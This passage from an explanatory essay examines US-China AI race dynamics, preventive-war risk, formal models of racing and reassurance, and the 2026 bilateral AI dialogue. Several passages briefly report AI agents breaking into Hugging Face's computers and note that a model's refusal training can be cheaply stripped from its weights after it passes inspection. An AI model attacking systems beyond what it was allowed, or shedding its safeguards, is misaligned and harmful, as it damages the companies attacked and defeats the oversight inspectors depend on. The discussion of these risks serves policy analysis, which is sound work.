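This argument doesn't apply to most states, since they have no nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize less important territory. AI might even weaken existing nuclear forces for a time, and the steps a state took to restore them could themselves be dangerous. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological weapons.

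Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might find submarines or mobile launchers, or make missile defense work. Much depends on whether a rival would have time to respond. Fearon notes that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, and armed forces must then learn to use the weapon, which gives rivals time to adapt. His case is weaker for cyberattacks because software spreads without new factories. He admits he doesn't know whether one state could protect its own networks while disabling its rival's.

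### Attacks based on false beliefs

Leaders might start a war even if Fearon is right, because they would act on their beliefs about AI. Mueller argues that stability depends more on those beliefs than on how close anyone is to AGI. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have the same reason for a preventive attack as one that was right.

Commercial competition makes such mistakes more likely. Companies that need investors have good reason to describe AI as transformative, and Chinese military leaders may interpret those claims as signs of a threat. Mueller warns that the US government has relatively little influence over what people believe about AGI.

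Fear doesn't always lead to an attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders saw no better choice, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race decisively might feel similarly. But he also thinks China may have no interest in attacking. It could let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy their work and try to make better use of it.

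Mueller expects large attacks to be easier to deter than small ones. The United States would know who had bombed its data centers and could retaliate, but it might not know who had corrupted a training run or killed a researcher. An attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Small attacks can still lead to a war if the victim finds out.

Some defenses would make matters worse. Destroying a rival's weapons in advance might prevent an attack, but it would also convince the rival that war was coming. Mueller prefers measures that don't threaten anyone, such as spreading AI work over more sites and getting better at tracing attacks. A company might resist paying for the extra sites because they would make it less efficient.

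### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have come. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She reasons that longer uncertainty creates more chances for a fatal mistake, so faster development could be safer if states could follow one another's progress through published test results and the size of data centers.

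Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. Companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but outside testers now often get only a few days to a few weeks to test a model. He acknowledges that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also thinks a state might have only weeks to decide whether a rival was about to gain an overwhelming lead, whereas the superpowers had years to figure out how nuclear deterrence should work.

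Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Even a race that is much faster by Kreps's standards could therefore be slow by Brundage's.

Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Companies in a close race have more to lose by revealing their methods, as OpenAI's secrecy about o1 suggests, so a faster race could make each month of it more uncertain. She also expects AGI to calm crises by predicting how each side would react. But Fearon doubts that any computer could predict whether two states will go to war, because too much relevant information is hidden and small events can change the outcome.

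### When more building makes the builder less safe

An advanced technology can endanger the state that builds it even if no rival responds. Suppose that in Case 2 of the model, where two states profit equally, each unit also creates a risk of accidents that costs both states 1. Each state counts the harm to itself but not to the other, so it builds until

12 − 0.25*x* − 1 = 4, or *x* = 28.

A state facing a rival with 28 units needs 24 to protect itself from attack. The last 4 units it builds add nothing to that protection, and their accident risk is a loss of 4, so they make the state less safe. It builds them anyway because they earn enough to cover both their cost and the accident risk.

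In the original Case 2, the states had no reason to limit what they built. Now each state would be better off by 2 if both stopped at 24, which is still above each state's new requirement of 22. Shared dangers can therefore make an agreement worthwhile even when the technology is profitable and neither state fears attack.

In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states take such risks to win a race. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can use what it has or wait. Using a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, unless its rival wins first. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is between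 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states.

A simplified case shows how a state that is behind might reason. Suppose it will certainly lose unless it gambles now. The gamble has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster, and if neither happens the state loses anyway. It gambles if

*d* + (1 − *w* − *d*)*e* < *e*, or *e* > *d* / (*w* + *d*).

If a state has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, it gambles when *e* is above 0.2. If its chance of winning is only 5 percent and the risk of disaster is the same, it gambles only when *e* is above about 0.67. A state is therefore most likely to gamble when it hates losing and has a real chance to win.

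In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find that when a capable state has fallen behind a bitter enemy, it cuts corners on safety. If that state catches up, the shared danger falls because it can reach the same level of performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. American chip controls could therefore make a disaster less likely if they left China far behind, but more likely if they left it close enough to cut corners on safety.

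Safer technology can also increase the danger. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each use has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither uses it. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Lower enmity, by contrast, never makes a disaster more likely in the model.

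These results assume that winning the race is worth such risks. If Fearon is right that coming second doesn't threaten a nuclear power's survival, losing does less harm and a state that is behind has less reason to gamble. Its leaders may still gamble if they don't believe this.

### What current AI systems show

A decisive advantage would probably require a lead that rivals could not quickly close. DeepSeek took only four months to release a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, which fits Katzke and Futerman's view that rivals could match gradual progress. A future lead could still last longer.

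A leap could come if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold speedup would compress ten years of development into one. Their figure illustrates what fully automated research might do, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research of 2025. It isn't evidence that such a speedup has happened.

There is better evidence that AI could help people cause serious harm than that it could give one state a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some advanced systems without safeguards against biological weapons already outperform experts on many virology tests. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can attack a real company's computers. Neither example shows that AI could find submarines, track mobile launchers or disable nuclear weapons that a state keeps off outside networks.

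Kreps points out that much of a developer's progress lies in private data, code and computers, which outsiders have trouble judging. A rival government can try the products a company sells, but it can't learn from them everything the company's unreleased systems could do.

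## Can a state keep building and still reassure its rivals?

Giving up a profitable technology might show that a state has no wish to expand, but few such states would try it because they would lose so much. If the United States closed a tenth of its data centers to reassure China, American companies would lose income, and Chinese officials might still suspect that the companies had closed the least useful ones. A state that intends to keep building has to reassure its rivals through the way it builds, shares or uses the technology. Ideally, it would keep its civilian income and lose only the ability to attack or coerce others.

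### Making military AI easy to recognize

Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, but in the collection by Kreps and colleagues they suggest how arms control might still work. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree on common standards for building AI into weapons. Members might give military systems distinct hardware, watermarks that others can verify, or special safety protocols. An attack drone would then have some feature that a delivery drone lacks, so a rival could recognize it without searching the civilian drone industry.

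The proposal treats AI as an ingredient of weapons, like the internal combustion engine, so it leaves AI itself unregulated. Not every country needs to join, but the leading AI powers and their main companies must, and they must choose markers that outsiders can observe and members can enforce. Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that AGI could arrive in the early to mid-2030s, which would leave a fairly short time to set standards.

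They think rival governments have a common interest in such markers. States that can see each other's military AI can deceive each other less easily, and they can still agree to limit it later. Companies might join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standards, or would help with the cost of meeting them. Companies that refused might also lose access to valuable markets. Higher prices for military systems are probably the weakest of these incentives for the largest American companies, because even a generous premium on the Pentagon's purchases would be small beside their civilian business. The threat of losing civilian customers would matter much more to them.

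A security-seeking state gives up little by marking its weapons, since an arsenal deters better when others know about it. Marking would stop a greedy state that hoped to arm in secret from doing so, unless it kept some unmarked weapons in reserve. But a greedy state strong enough to expand openly could mark all its weapons and lose nothing.

A bigger problem is that markers identify current military systems, but a rival also worries about civilian systems that could be converted to military use later. In Case 3 of the earlier model, markers that the first state could ignore once a war began would leave the rival's requirement at 26 units. If military use required special hardware that only half of the first state's units had, the requirement would fall to 18. The cartel's standards would therefore reassure rivals much more if they made conversion slow. That may be possible for drones and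 missiles, but it is much harder for software that plans cyberattacks, because it can run on the same chips as a program that tests a bank's defenses.

### Binding oneself not to exploit a lead

A state might also keep building but promise never to use a decisive advantage against its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. Under their proposal, the United States would commit not to "trample" other countries, meaning to threaten their survival. It could begin without anyone else's agreement, and it would act out of self-interest, because rivals that feared for their survival might launch a preventive attack.

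Their formal model shows why a large sacrifice would not be enough to reassure rivals. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war. Trampling its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive government would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance to gain 50. Since the aggressive government would sacrifice more, a sacrifice can't show that a government is restrained. The same is true of losses that a government bears later whatever it does.

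A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works better. If *V* is the gain from trampling and *m* is the penalty, an aggressive government keeps its promise when

*m* ≥ *V*.

With a penalty of at least 50, both kinds of government would make the promise and keep it. The rival still wouldn't know which kind it faced, but it would be safe from either. This kind of reassurance doesn't depend on knowing a state's motives, which dual-use technology makes hard to read.

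The source of so large a penalty is much less clear. American voters may forgive a president who breaks a promise to an adversary, although Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) that concluded that fear of punishment by voters can make assurances credible. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that could impose its will on them. Economic growth from AI could make a sum that looks enormous today seem trivial later. The government that has to keep the promise may also be different from the one that made it.

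Patell and Guest describe several measures that the United States could combine. The last three are more speculative because they need new technology or a willingness to give up sovereignty that no American government has shown.

| **Measure** | **How it would work** | **Main weakness** |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplomacy** | Officials repeat the promise regularly and stress shared benefits, such as cures for diseases | Talk costs nothing |
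| **Rules for AI models** | Developers instruct models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Models don't follow such instructions reliably |
| **Controls in chips** | The hardware prevents AI from having certain dangerous abilities | The technology may take several years to develop |
| **Appointments and oversight** | Presidents appoint people with records of restraint, and Congress gets more say over first strikes and secret weapons | Officials leave office, and laws have gaps |
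| **Escrow** | A third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its promise | A much stronger United States might take them back |
| **Active shields** | Weapons fire only in response to an attack, or shut down when they enter certain areas | The state could trick the weapons or build others |
| **Automatic degradation** | A first strike locks or destroys some of the attacker's own key assets | An enemy could fake the trigger |

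The law could have large gaps. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic degradation. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

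Escrow comes closest to leaving an honest state's profits intact. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. American companies would still earn money from the chips, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. An aggressive government would then have to strike its rival and the chips at the same time. But the United States has spent four years trying to keep China from getting its best chips, and it would be reluctant to place them with a host that China trusted to seize them.

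Some measures could also backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close. Promises about the Pentagon's systems also wouldn't cover everything that worries Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as part of American state power.

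A guarantee that AI *could not* help with trampling would be stronger than any penalty, but it would conflict with AI's civilian uses. Developers would have to block more than weapons design, because ordinary research in physics or biology may also lead to weapons. They would also have to ensure that a restricted model never helped build an unrestricted successor. A guarantee that broad might prevent the discoveries that made the technology worth building, so the state would again be giving up civilian value to reassure its rivals.

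The hardest rivals to reassure are those that feel sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not fully reassure such rivals, though many measures together with technical breakthroughs might. They are more hopeful about rivals that have doubts. Suppose a rival would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. The rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 12 percent chance, so the rival attacks. If restraint lowered the last figure to 40 percent, the combined chance would be 8 percent and the rival would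 wait. If the rival were already certain about the first two, the same restraint would only lower its estimate from 60 to 40 percent, and it would still attack.

### Sharing the technology or its benefits

A state that is ahead could offer its rival part of what it has gained in return for an end to the race. This bargain has a precedent in nuclear policy, where states that renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections can get help with civilian nuclear technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager find that sharing works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

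A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how such a range can arise. Finishing first is worth 100 to either state. The trailing state's chance of winning is 50 percent, minus 2 percentage points for each month it is behind. The haste of a race also causes accidents, which lower each state's payoff by 10 on average. If the trailing state agrees to stop, the leader shares some of its knowledge for civilian use. Each month's worth of shared knowledge raises the trailing state's payoff by 2 and lowers the leader's by 2.

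| **Gap** | **Chance that the state behind wins** | **What racing is worth to it** | **Value of everything the leader could share** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 months** | 40% | 30 | 10 |
| **15 months** | 20% | 10 | 30 |
| **22 months** | 6% | −4 | 44 |

When the gap is 5 months, the leader has so little extra knowledge that the rival would do better by racing even if the leader shared all of it. When the gap is 15 months, the leader can persuade the rival to stop by sharing slightly more than 5 months of knowledge. The leader then keeps almost 90, whereas a race would give it 70 on average. When the gap is 22 months, the rival has so little hope of winning that it would stop anyway, so the leader has no reason to share knowledge. With these numbers, the bargain works when the gap is between 10 and 20 months.

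Sharing the knowledge would require agreement from both governments and from the companies that own it. The rival may also cheat by keeping what it has learned and racing after all. After receiving 5 months' worth of knowledge, it is only 10 months behind, and racing is worth 20 to it instead of 10. A promise to use the knowledge only for civilian purposes gives little protection if the same knowledge improves military systems.

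Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises offering benefits that continue only while the other side behaves well. The leading state could, for instance, sell access to its AI models over the internet and keep the models themselves at home. But a rival that fears a cutoff has little reason to stop racing in return for something the leading state can withdraw. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they can buy under license, because China was building up its own chip industry.

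Sharing also doesn't prove that the leader is peaceful. In the example, a leader that values winning at 100 gains up to 20 from the bargain when the gap is 15 months. A greedy leader that values winning at 150 gains up to 30, because it gives up little to secure its victory. But a greedy state would lose a lot by sharing technology that only helps its rival resist. If the United States helped China repair flaws in the software that runs its power grid, it would lose very little unless it had hoped to attack the grid. Mueller warns that sharing technology can also increase a rival's ability to attack, so the leader would have to choose carefully what to share.

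He suggests that even an international AI project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain the project. The allies would need real control, since a greedy United States could easily invite partners whose objections it could ignore.

The gap between the United States and China may be too small for a large bargain, at least in AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder. But Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If American officials believe the gap is very large, they will see no need to make concessions, and Chinese officials will see no reason to stop building if they believe it is very small.

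### Limiting uses and checking facilities

States could also leave most AI unrestricted and limit only a few uses, such as launching weapons without a human decision, or a few facilities, such as the largest data centers. Banning a few uses would have almost no effect on the civilian economy, so an honest state could easily accept the ban. A greedy state could also accept it easily if it never planned to let a computer start a war or thought nobody could catch it cheating. Inspections make it harder to accept a limit in bad faith, because a state with a secret project must give it up or risk exposure.

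Patell and Guest, drawing on work by Baker and colleagues, divide checking into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the AI systems they know about lack the forbidden abilities or would refuse to use them. They would also have to confirm that no other powerful systems exist. Methods for the first task are at an early stage, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout a country.

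| **What a state might claim** | **What inspectors could examine** | **What they could not yet rule out** |
|---|---|---|
| **This data center stays below an agreed size** | Its chips and electricity use | Military work on the chips it has |
| **This model refuses to help design weapons** | Its answers to test requests | Requests nobody tested, or later changes to the model |
| **We have no undeclared models of this power** | Chip sales and large users of electricity | Hidden data centers, or secret use of known ones |
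| **A person approves every major attack** | Written rules and exercises | What commanders would do in a war |

Changes made to a model after inspection are an especially awkward problem. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A model could therefore pass an inspection and help design weapons the next day. Inspectors would need to know that the state was still running the model they had tested, and the developer would want to show them this without revealing how it built the model.

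Large data centers are easier to find than altered models, but chips still go missing, as the flow of restricted Nvidia chips to China suggests. A treaty would have the advantage of both governments' consent, but each would also have more to gain from hiding chips.

Limits on size may also lose their value as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model needs a 1,000-megawatt data center today, and the power it needs halves every year. After five years, about 31 megawatts would be enough, and inspectors would have to find a much smaller building. In the example from Coe and Vaynman's model, when the chance that a secret attempt to arm would succeed doubled, the share of attempts that inspectors had to catch more than doubled. Even a modest improvement in efficiency could therefore ruin an agreement that had been working.

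Both governments would have to let inspectors into buildings that mostly belong to companies. Counting chips would reveal less than examining models, so states could probably accept it sooner. But a count shows only how much computing a state can do, and its rival worries more about what the computing is for.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first official US-China dialogue on AI under the current arrangement in September 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

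The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the break-in wasn't deliberate. A greedy state would also want to avoid an accidental war, so its willingness to use the channel reveals little about its aims.

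The September statements didn't define an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the notifications. The state media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed similar questions for the November round, including how quickly a government must report and what happens if it doesn't. It also called for a common scale for grading AI risks.

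Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could later help inspectors, but a government can describe its tests without letting anyone check its models.

In a CNBC interview after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent left the scope of their understanding on human involvement in military decisions unclear, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or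 be monitored. According to the Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly that AI should always remain under human control.

None of these announcements limits how much either country may build. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for November 27. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to allow such talks, but he considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.
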